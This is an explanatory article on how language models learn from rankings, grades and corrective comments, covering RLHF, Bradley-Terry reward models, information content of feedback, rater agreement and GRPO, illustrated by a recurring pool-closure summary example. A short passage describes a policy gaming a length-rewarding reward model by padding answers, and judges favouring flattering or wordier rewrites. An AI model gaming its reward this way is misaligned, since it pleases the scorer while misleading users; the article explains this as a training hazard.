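# How much language models learn from rankings, praise and grades compared with comments that say what to change

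## Kinds of rater feedback and how they reach the model

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to give users what they want, so developers train it further on judgements of its answers. Raters mostly give quick judgements by picking the better of two answers, clicking a thumb up or down, or giving a grade. Less often, they write down what is wrong with an answer or fix it themselves.

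Feedback is actionable when the rater's comment, correction or edit shows what to change, and non-actionable when the rater only judges how good an output is or which of several is best. The rater can be a person or a language model. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing practice of having one language model judge another's answers, chiefly because human labelling is slow and expensive.

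### From one choice to a trained model

Raters' judgements usually reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. In its standard form, developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then fit a reward model to raters' judgements so that it can score new outputs in the raters' place. Finally, they train the language model, which researchers call the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

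Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a news story. In the story, a town council votes seven to four to close the public swimming pool for eighteen months while builders replace the roof. The policy produces two answers. Answer A reads: "The council will close the public pool while builders replace its roof. It reopens in eighteen months." Answer B reads: "By seven votes to four, the council has decided to shut the public pool for three years. Builders will replace the roof." B includes the vote, which A leaves out, but gets the length of the closure wrong. A rater picks Answer A.

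Raters can enter more information than training uses. In early work by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raters saw a conversation with two candidate replies and chose a point on an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other. They could also add notes. Lambert points out that the developers reduced the eight steps to a binary signal when they trained the reward model. A record of which of two outputs a rater judged better is called a preference label. Some developers keep slightly more information. For Llama-2-Chat, Meta used the strength of the preference to set a margin by which the preferred reply's score should exceed the other's, as Jiang and colleagues explain. Either way, the label is relative, so a rater may prefer one reply even when both are wrong.

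To turn such labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* dates to 1952. The reward model assigns each answer a number $r$, given the prompt $x$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

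Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to minimise $-\log P$ for the choices that raters made. If the rater chose A but the reward model starts out scoring B one point higher, the model has given that choice a probability of only 27%. The loss is then about 1.31, and the update pushes A's score up and B's down. Once A leads by three points, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair hardly moves the weights. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

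This procedure assumes that one number can represent what a rater wants. According to the same RLHF Book lecture, the justification goes back to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. Essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF. Raters' preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the score combines into one. The rater of the pool summaries may well have liked B's mention of the vote, but the label records only the overall preference.

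A scalar reward model gives each output a single number. It generally has the same architecture as a language model, with a final layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) to the score. A generative reward model instead writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Its training data may still consist only of preference labels.

Next comes the policy. It produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the quantity

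$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty the policy can overfit to the reward model, earning high scores for answers that people would not in fact prefer.

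Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group average. It then makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the policy directly on labelled pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a reference model as the baseline.

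In the version with a scalar reward model, the rater is no longer involved when the policy is updated. The policy receives a number for each of its new answers, and that number reflects the mistake about the pool only if the reward model has learned, from this pair and many others, to give lower scores to answers that misreport facts. The preference label doesn't record which two words in B were wrong, even if the rater knew.

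### What each kind of feedback tells the learner

Raters could give much more information than which response they prefer. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the range with a cup of coffee. If a customer gives only a score, the person making the coffee has to guess what to change. If the customer says the temperature is "not quite right", the maker can stop worrying about acidity, roast or sweetness, but still doesn't know whether the next cup should be hotter or colder. "Too hot" gives the direction of change but not the amount, so the next cup may be too cold.

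The distinction comes from numerical optimisation. A search procedure that has access only to the value of a function must try out points and compare the results. With the gradient, the slope at the current point, it can move straight towards better values. Nie and colleagues call a comment directional if it works like a gradient, and they went on to test the analogy on language models. (The word has a second use in this field: Lambert applies "directional" to a thumb up or down, which in the coffee example would be no more than a score.)

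Answer B, the summary with the wrong closure time, can receive feedback at every level from a verdict to a finished replacement.

| Kind of feedback | What the rater supplies for answer B | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or a grade | A thumb down, or 2 out of 5 | Where the fault lies and what would be better |
| Ranking | A is better than B | Which of the differences between A and B mattered |
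| Faulty attribute or step | "The length of the closure is wrong" | Whether the true figure is higher or lower |
| Direction of change | "The closure is shorter than that" | How much shorter |
| Correction | "three years" becomes "eighteen months" | Which other summaries need a similar change |
| Full demonstration | A new summary in the rater's own words | Where B fell short of it, and which of its features matter |

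Praise, grades and rankings are non-actionable, while a stated direction and a correction are clearly actionable. A named attribute is a borderline case, because the rater shows where a change is needed but not what it should be. Marks on single steps of a solution are also borderline. In work by Lightman and colleagues that Jiang and colleagues cite, each step of a mathematical argument had a label of positive, negative or neutral. A negative label shows where the error is but not how to fix it. A demonstration, by contrast, provides a complete target but no diagnosis of what went wrong in the attempt.

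The order is open to dispute at the lower end. Jiang and colleagues regard scores as more informative than rankings, because a score shows the degree of a preference and a ranking does not. For a learner that needs to know what to change, a ranking has the advantage that a better answer comes with it, to be set beside the worse one. (How many bits each judgement carries is a separate calculation.)

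*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives exact definitions of several kinds of feedback for agents that act in a sequence of steps, called a trajectory. A rating assigns a trajectory a number from a fixed range, and a comparison is a choice between two trajectories. Descriptive feedback attaches a value to a particular state and action. A correction consists of a trajectory $\xi$ and a change $\Delta\xi$, and the rater endorses the sum $\xi + \Delta\xi$. A demonstration is a whole trajectory provided by the rater. Under these definitions, every correction contains a comparison, because a rater who endorses $\xi + \Delta\xi$ has implicitly ranked it above $\xi$.

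A collection of feedback is not necessarily more useful because each piece is more detailed. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when the underlying reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, comparisons leave less ambiguity about it than demonstrations or corrections do. This is because comparisons can rank any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration or correction bears only on trajectories with the same starting point. Much of this advantage disappears for language models, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. The proof also concerns what each kind of feedback can establish when it is available in full, so it does not show how much one comment is worth compared with one ranking. And in the proof, a correction is only evidence that the corrected version is better, which is the same information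 a preference label would record.

### Evaluation and guidance in research on teaching

Education researchers made a similar distinction well before developers trained language models on ratings. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) surveys this research and adapts it to language models. Kulhavy and Stock (1989) divided feedback into verification, which marks the answer as correct or incorrect, and elaboration, which is all other information. Hattie and Timperley later said feedback should answer three questions for the learner: what the goal is, how the learner is doing, and what to do next. A grade gives information about the learner's progress but not about the next step.

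Borges and colleagues derive four kinds of feedback content from such models. Feedback can describe the learner's status (what was right or wrong), show the goal (a correct answer or a worked example), give instructions for another attempt, or add peripheral material such as a clarification of the task. Preference labels provide little of this content because, as they observe, scoring A above B conveys little about the quality of either response and nothing about how to improve them.

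Teachers also treat finding a fault and helping with it as separate skills. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, built a rubric for feedback to programming students with separate criteria for identifying a flaw and giving actionable guidance. Another criterion rewards feedback that doesn't reveal the answer, so that students can still solve the problem themselves. Developers training a model usually have no such reason to withhold a correction, which is one way training differs from teaching. Feedback can also harm human learners' performance, as Kluger and DeNisi (1996) found in 38% of the cases they analysed. Borges and colleagues leave motivation and emotion out of their framework because these currently have no counterpart in language models, and they acknowledge that the framework still needs empirical testing.

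### Vague critiques and hidden edits

A critique is a written assessment of an output's strengths and faults, and it may or may not indicate what to change. "Clear and well organised, but misleading in places" is a critique of answer B, but it is hardly more useful for revising B than a score of 2 out of 5. Borges and colleagues complain that researchers often group together comments as different as "write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the solution" and "should be contextually relevant and easy to check". Someone revising an answer can carry out the first directly. The second clarifies what the task requires but leaves the learner to work out how to meet it.

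Developers may do a good deal of work to produce a bare ranking. They can build a ranked pair from grades by matching the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. They can also build a pair without any rater's judgement. In an example from Lambert, a model writes two poems about a goldfish, one with the requirement that every sentence start with the letter g and one without it. The poem that meets the requirement becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one.

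Edits can also enter the data as pairwise comparisons. Jiang and colleagues class edited answers as a special case in which an editor corrects an answer with as few changes as possible, and the dataset records the corrected version as the winner and the original as the loser. In an adversarial variant, the editor starts from a good answer and damages it slightly. Suppose a rater had changed "three years" to "eighteen months" in answer B and left the rest alone. The resulting label would look just like the one that put A above B. But A and B differ in wording, order and whether they mention the vote, while B and its corrected version differ only in the length of the closure, so comparing them shows where the error was. The standard Bradley-Terry loss treats such a pair like any other. Guo and colleagues, whose method the survey describes, use the edit directly by assigning rewards to the edited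 tokens.

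## How much information a ranking, a grade or a comment carries

Information theory puts a number on how much anyone can learn from a message. Before the rater has compared the two summaries of the pool story, the verdict is uncertain, and entropy measures that uncertainty. For a judgement whose possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

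Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and $n$ outcomes then give $\log_2 n$ bits. On average, a learner can't get more information from a judgement than its entropy. It usually gets less, because raters make mistakes and judgements also vary for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Upper limits

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A ranking of $K$ answers without ties has $K!$ possible orders, so it carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. Jiang and colleagues describe how the developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, trained their reward model on every pair within each ranking. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but the 36 labels together carry at most 18.5 bits because many follow from the others. For example,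 if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

A grade on a seven-point scale carries at most $\log_2 7$, or 2.8 bits. Grades for nine answers could carry up to 25.3 bits, more than a ranking of the same nine. A ranking can carry more than seven-point grades only when there are at least seventeen answers. Each rating on the eight-step preference scale in Anthropic's early work could carry at most 3 bits, and converting it to a binary label kept at most 1.

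Raters seldom use every point of a scale equally often. Suppose that 95% of the users who click a thumb click the thumb up. The entropy of a click is then

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

When about 5% of clicks are thumbs down, a thousand clicks carry less than a third of the information that a thousand evenly split ones could. Most of that information comes from the rare thumbs down, which carry 4.3 bits each, compared with only 0.07 for each thumb up.

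Agreement also looks better than it is when raters give almost every answer the same judgement. Two raters who each praised 95% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. The materials may well have been good, but an annotator who accepts everything gives no information about which ones are better.

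### What disagreement between raters takes away

A preference label carries its full bit only if the rater is always right. Take two raters who agree on 73% of pairs, and assume that each picks the better answer with the same probability $q$, that they err independently, and that either answer is equally likely to be better. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

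The solution above one half is $q \approx 0.839$, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. Subtracting the entropy of the errors from 1 bit leaves $1 - H(0.839) \approx 0.36$ bits per label. A developer would need nearly three of these labels to get as much information as one perfect label provides.

Some published agreement rates are above 73% and others are below it. Human annotators who checked 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, agreed almost 80% of the time, compared with a reference range of 60–75%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was 57.6% among the three annotators who picked winners for *AttuneBench* (2026), a conversation-based test of emotional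 intelligence in language models.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a less common measurement, how often raters agree with themselves. Participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. These ten preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
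|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators on general prompts | about 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| The two raters in the calculation above | 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 83% | 0.34 |
| Raters with themselves after three days | 68.0% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Annotators on emotional conversations | 57.6% | 69% | 0.11 |

The last two columns apply the same formula to each agreement rate, so they depend on the same assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that raters judge independently. Raters who all prefer long answers, or who all lack the expertise to notice an error, will agree more often without being right more often. The formula also cannot produce an agreement rate below 50% for any value of $q$, yet one pair of annotators in *AttuneBench* agreed only 49.1% of the time.

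*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared each person only with themselves, so differences in taste can't explain the reversals. Participants repeated strong preferences more often (34 of 46) than slight ones (17 of 29). With so few comparisons, the overall repeat rate is uncertain by about eleven percentage points either way. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and kept only 291 clear preferences from their 821 usable judgements for the reward model.

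The subject of a judgement seems to matter more than the year in which researchers collected it. Among the experts on research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, which under the assumptions above gives 0.40 and 0.27 bits per label. The number of available labels matters too. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39.18% of the items. This implies that any two of them agreed on about 57%, nearly the same as in *AttuneBench*. But random guesses would agree 25% of the time with four labels and 50% with two, so the four-label agreement is much stronger evidence of shared judgement.

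A reward model can match an expert's labels more often than experts match each other's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' agreement rate, 71.4%, as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels, and its own model reached 65.68%. But if each expert is right 83% of the time, a model that always picked the better report would match an expert's label 83% of the time. The limit is also higher than the agreement rate if there is no right answer and experts simply differ. If 70% of them prefer one report, two experts chosen at random agree 58% of the time, but a model that predicts the majority view matches an individual expert 70% of the time.

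### Why a near-tie is informative and noisy

These calculations concern only which answer is better. A reward model also has to learn how much better it is, and the pairs that raters find hard to judge are the most useful for this.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability $p$ that a rater prefers response A to response B depends on A's lead in reward. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. A single comparison provides $p(1-p)$ of Fisher information about the lead, which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 when A leads by three points. The logistic curve relating the lead to $p$ is steepest at a tie. The first point of lead raises $p$ by 23 percentage points, and the fourth raises it by 3. With 100 labels on each pair, a developer could estimate the lead with a standard error of about 0.2 points near a tie and 0.47 points at a three-point lead.

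A single label from a near-tie is almost useless for deciding which answer is better. If A leads by 0.1 points, raters prefer it 52.5% of the time, and one label carries about 0.002 bits of information about which answer is ahead. With a three-point lead, it carries 0.72 bits. Developers who collect one label per pair therefore rely on the reward model to combine evidence from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that the success of RLHF suggests reward models implicitly learn some of the strength of preferences.

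An even split among raters is not enough to make a pair useful. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the Fisher information for a reward that is a weighted sum of features $\Phi$ as

$$\sum_i (\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^\top\, p_i(1-p_i)$$

Raters will split evenly between two almost identical answers, but the answers' features hardly differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much any feature is worth. The best pairs contain answers that differ in many ways but only moderately in reward. One study likens a pair with a large gap in reward to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The study compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, on two datasets and with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two rules from the classical theory of experimental design gave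 the best and most stable results.

All of this assumes that raters notice the differences that matter. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$\eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference a rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the rater pays to it, and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring the first answer. Raters may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious fault that is hard to spot. Someone who hasn't read the story about the pool might well find answers A and B equally good, even though B doubles the length of the closure. In both cases the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Its Fisher information about the reward, however, is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, which is zero if nobody notices the fault.

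More labels don't resolve the ambiguity, because without other evidence they reveal only the product $\beta\Delta$. Even when the level of attention is known, lower attention means more labels are needed. By Xing's bound, telling a one-point lead from a one-point deficit with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when $\beta = 1$ and at least 325 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. Most raters choose the better answer in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises B's score.

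Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. No set of scores with one score per model could fully account for the votes ($p = 0.008$), but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss was sampling noise. The votes also came from many people with different prompts, which could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

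Xing reanalysed an older perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people answered faster when it was large. Annotation platforms could also record response times for text, though judging bars is much simpler than judging summaries.

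### Counting what a comment rules out

A comment can have far higher entropy than a label, but much of that information may be irrelevant. Suppose a learner knows only that the pool will close for a multiple of six months, up to four years. If the eight possible lengths are equally likely, the learner needs 3 bits to identify the right one.

The closure lasted three years in answer B and eighteen months in answer A. The comment "The length of the closure is wrong" on answer B rules out one length and gives 0.19 bits. "The closure is shorter than that" leaves five of the eight possible lengths and gives 0.68 bits, while "eighteen months" gives all 3 bits. A preference for A could give 1 bit, because only the four lengths up to two years are closer to A's figure than to B's. But the learner gets that bit only if it already knows that the rater preferred A because of the length of the closure.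 A comment that identifies the error may therefore rule out fewer lengths than a preference could, but it shows the learner which part of the answer to look at.

The wording of the comment also adds entropy. If the rater could have expressed the correction in sixteen equally likely ways, the choice between them adds 4 bits, none of which are about the pool. A page of random text would have very high entropy but no value. The number of bits or words in a comment is therefore a poor measure of how much a learner can get from it.

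### A theory of learning from comments

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) measure how much a learner can rule out from feedback. In their setting, the learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as an answer to a question, and receives feedback in words. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner's regret is the total reward it lost by not choosing the best action every time.

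The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that determines the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow it. A hypothesis verifier checks a hypothesis $\eta$ against the feedback $o$ on an action $a$ and returns a loss $\ell(a,o,\eta)$, which is zero if they are consistent and up to 1 if they are not. The verifier can rule a hypothesis out but can't confirm one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the learner guesses the result of a coin toss, and the coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 10% or 50%. If the learner guesses heads and hears "match", the verifier eliminates only the hypothesis that the chance is 0. A remark that the coin seems to favour tails could also count against the 50% hypothesis.

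How quickly such feedback settles the hidden reward depends on what they call the transfer eluder dimension. A new action $a$ is dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2 \quad\text{implies}\quad |r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|\le\epsilon$$

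Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback that would follow if $\eta'$ were true, $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest expected loss any hypothesis could have on that feedback, $r_\eta(a)$ is the reward under $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. In words, two hypotheses that the earlier feedback doesn't distinguish must also predict almost the same reward for the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action is dependent on those before it, at some tolerance of at least $\epsilon$. A low dimension means that a few pieces of feedback determine the reward of every remaining action. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite.

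Their main example is a problem with $L$ reasoning steps and $S$ options at each step. As with a combination lock, only one sequence is correct. That sequence earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The table uses five steps with ten options each. Its last column, which applies the entropy formula to the feedback on a random first attempt, is not part of their theory.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | $S=10$, $L=5$ | Bits from the first attempt |
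|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $S^L$ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first error | $S \times L$ | 50 | 0.5 |
| Correction of the first error | $L$ | 5 | 3.7 |
| Demonstration of all steps | constant | constant | 16.6 |

If the learner is told only whether an attempt is right or wrong, each failure eliminates one of 100,000 sequences. If it is also told where the first error is, it can solve one step at a time, trying up to ten options for each. If it is given the correction, it doesn't have to try the options and needs at most one correction per step. A demonstration provides the whole solution, which takes 16.6 bits to specify. The verdict on a random first attempt carries so little information because the learner can almost always predict it, as with constant praise.

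### How far the theory reaches

The orders in the table are upper limits on the dimension, not numbers of attempts. Xu and colleagues prove a general guarantee in which regret grows with the square root of the dimension, so reducing the dimension from 100,000 to 50 divides that factor by about 45, not 2,000. A problem with a high dimension can still be easy. If the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the other actions' rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner can succeed immediately.

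The largest improvement in the table, from roughly 100,000 to 50, also doesn't depend on language. It happens because the rater reports partial success, and a sufficiently fine grade can do that too. If a grade of 2 out of 5 meant two correct steps before the first error, it would contain the same information as a comment giving the error's position. The further drop from roughly 50 to 5 comes from telling the learner what to change.

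The lock example doesn't include rankings, though Xu and colleagues include comparisons between actions in their general framework. Their proof that feedback is no harder to learn from than reward applies only when the feedback lets the verifier distinguish hypotheses with different rewards, and comparisons don't meet this condition. In the lock example, a rater who considered only the final result would nearly always find two random attempts equally wrong, while a rater who preferred the attempt with more correct steps would give the learner useful information. So the ratio of 100,000 to 5 is not an estimate of how many preference labels one correction is worth.

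The theory also assumes that feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest average loss. Random mistakes by raters are acceptable because they average out over many comments. But if raters consistently but wrongly believe that the pool will close for two years, the learner will eventually reject the correct figure. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which presents a method for matching users with language models, accounts for this risk in a related analysis. Each unit of informative language lowers the upper limit on regret by one unit, and each unit of misleading language raises it by up to one unit.

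The learner must also be able to interpret the feedback. Xu and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm called HELiX. A language model proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback, suggests an action for each and scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action is best under all the hypotheses, HELiX chooses it. Otherwise, it tries the most promising action. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, HELiX earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned to a single action.

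Those experiments compare ways of using feedback rather than kinds of feedback, so they don't test the orders in the table. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that language models may not always propose hypotheses that reflect the feedback or score actions fairly. Their learner reads the feedback in context while solving the problem, and its weights don't change, so the guarantees don't cover how much a policy or reward model would retain after training on the same comments.

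## How a model learns from rankings and grades alone

A policy can learn to report the closure of the pool correctly even if no rater ever mentions the closure. Suppose it writes the correct "eighteen months" in one summary out of four and "three years" in the other three. The policy already produces the correct wording, so training only has to make it more common. Raters rank or grade the summaries, and each update makes the policy more likely to write ones like those they preferred.

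During training, a reward model scores answers in place of the raters, so it has to learn which features of an answer their judgements depended on. It can learn this from many labels together, but not from a single label, which holds at most one bit.

### How comparisons combine into a score

A simplified reward model might score a summary on only two features, awarding $w_a$ points if the facts are right and $w_l$ points for every ten words. A real reward model forms its own features inside a neural network but, like the simplified one, has to learn from labels how much each feature matters.

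Suppose raters compare 200 pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate summary. In 100 pairs the accurate summary is ten words shorter, and raters prefer it 73 times. In the other 100 it is ten words longer, and raters prefer it 88 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in score equals the logarithm of the odds, so

$$w_a - w_l = \ln\frac{73}{27} \approx 1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_a + w_l = \ln\frac{88}{12} \approx 2.0$$

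This gives $w_a \approx 1.5$ and $w_l \approx 0.5$. These raters value accuracy as much as thirty extra words, although none of them said so and every pair differed in both accuracy and length. The model can also predict choices between kinds of summaries that the raters never compared. It gives an accurate summary an 82% chance of being preferred to an inaccurate one of the same length. Between two accurate summaries, it gives the one with ten extra words a 62% chance. With 200 labels, each weight has a standard error of about 0.2, which more labels would reduce.

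Now suppose that the accurate summary was ten words longer in all 200 pairs, and that raters preferred it 88% of the time. The labels then determine only the sum of the weights, $w_a + w_l \approx 2$, so very different pairs of weights fit them equally well.

| Points for accuracy | Points per ten words | Chance that raters prefer the accurate summary if it is ten words longer | The same if it is ten words shorter |
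|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

More labels of the same kind can't narrow the choice. In Shen and colleagues' Fisher information formula, pairs whose features always differ in the same proportion contribute nothing to the estimate of $w_a - w_l$. The training procedure then determines what the model learns. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero would raise them equally, to one point each. A neural network may instead learn whichever feature is easier to compute, and length is easier to compute than accuracy.

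If the reward model gives points only for length, the policy will score higher by padding its summaries than by getting the figures right. A few dozen ranked pairs in which the accurate summary is shorter would rule out weights that reward only length. A comment about the facts would also rule them out, if the reward model could use it.

Features unrelated to the stated criterion can sway comparisons considerably. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges. After a judge rejected an answer, another model made that answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge compared the pair again. The judges reversed their verdict in about 35% of cases. Some of the rewritten answers may have been better. But the judges still favoured the altered versions in a further experiment, where both answers followed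 the same checkable formatting rules and the judges had to consider only those rules.

### How scores change the policy

GRPO turns the scores $r_1, r_2, \dots$ of a group of answers into advantages. In its usual form, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the pool story. One gives the right length for the closure and scores 1, and the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct summary has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has one of −0.58.

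Let the policy's probability of writing "eighteen months" be $\sigma(z)$, which is 25% when $z = -1.10$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of the correct figure at a rate of 0.75 and reduces that of the wrong figure at a rate of 0.25. Averaged over the group, the gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[1.73 \times 0.75 + 3 \times (-0.58) \times (-0.25)\big] \approx 0.43$$

With a step size of 1, which is large but makes the arithmetic easy, $z$ rises to −0.67 and the probability of the correct figure rises to 34%. Eight such updates would take it above 90% if each group contained correct and wrong summaries in proportion to the policy's probabilities. (The example leaves out the KL penalty.)

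GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a summary. In the correct summary, the sentence about the roof therefore becomes more probable along with the mention of the closure, even though the roof sentence had no effect on the score. Over many groups, these irrelevant changes tend to cancel out because similar sentences about the roof appear in both good and bad summaries.

If all four summaries score 1, the mean is also 1 and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all four score 0. Uniform praise and uniform failure therefore teach the policy nothing. When each answer has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that a group of $G$ answers all receive the same score is

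$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A policy that gets the closure right 1% of the time will produce no correct summary in 92% of groups of eight. With groups of 64, that falls to 53%, but the policy must generate eight times as much text. A policy that is right 95% of the time will get all eight summaries right in 66% of groups. If the policy never writes "eighteen months", ranking or grading its answers will not teach it to.

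Scalar reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, and GRPO can magnify small differences between scores. Because it divides by the standard deviation, scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A difference that may be only error in the reward model then changes the policy as much as a real one.

Learning by selection produced large gains before GRPO existed. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written. In 2022, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Both projects first fine-tuned the model on examples written by people, but further training on comparisons gave better results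 than fine-tuning alone.

### Choosing pairs and updating as labels arrive

Both of those projects needed tens of thousands of comparisons. Developers can reduce the number by choosing which pairs to show raters and by updating the policy while the labels are still coming in. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tested both ideas at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026).

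The baseline, offline RLHF, collects all its labels on answers from the original policy before training begins. The policy soon gives better answers than most of the ones that were labeled. The online version updates both the policy and the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, so raters always compare answers from the current policy.

The algorithm chooses pairs using 100 small networks attached to the reward model. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ where the labels so far don't settle which answer a rater would choose. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, each network predicts the rater's choice in every possible pair, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair with the highest variance in predictions. High variance means that the networks disagree, which is different from all of them predicting a near-tie. If every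 network gives answer A a 50% chance, the variance is zero. If half give it 90% and half give it 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and either choice by the rater will contradict half of the networks' predictions.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The algorithm ranked "positive" and "Neutral" as the most informative pair of answers, and "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" as the least informative. A rater choosing between the last two could express only a preference about wording.

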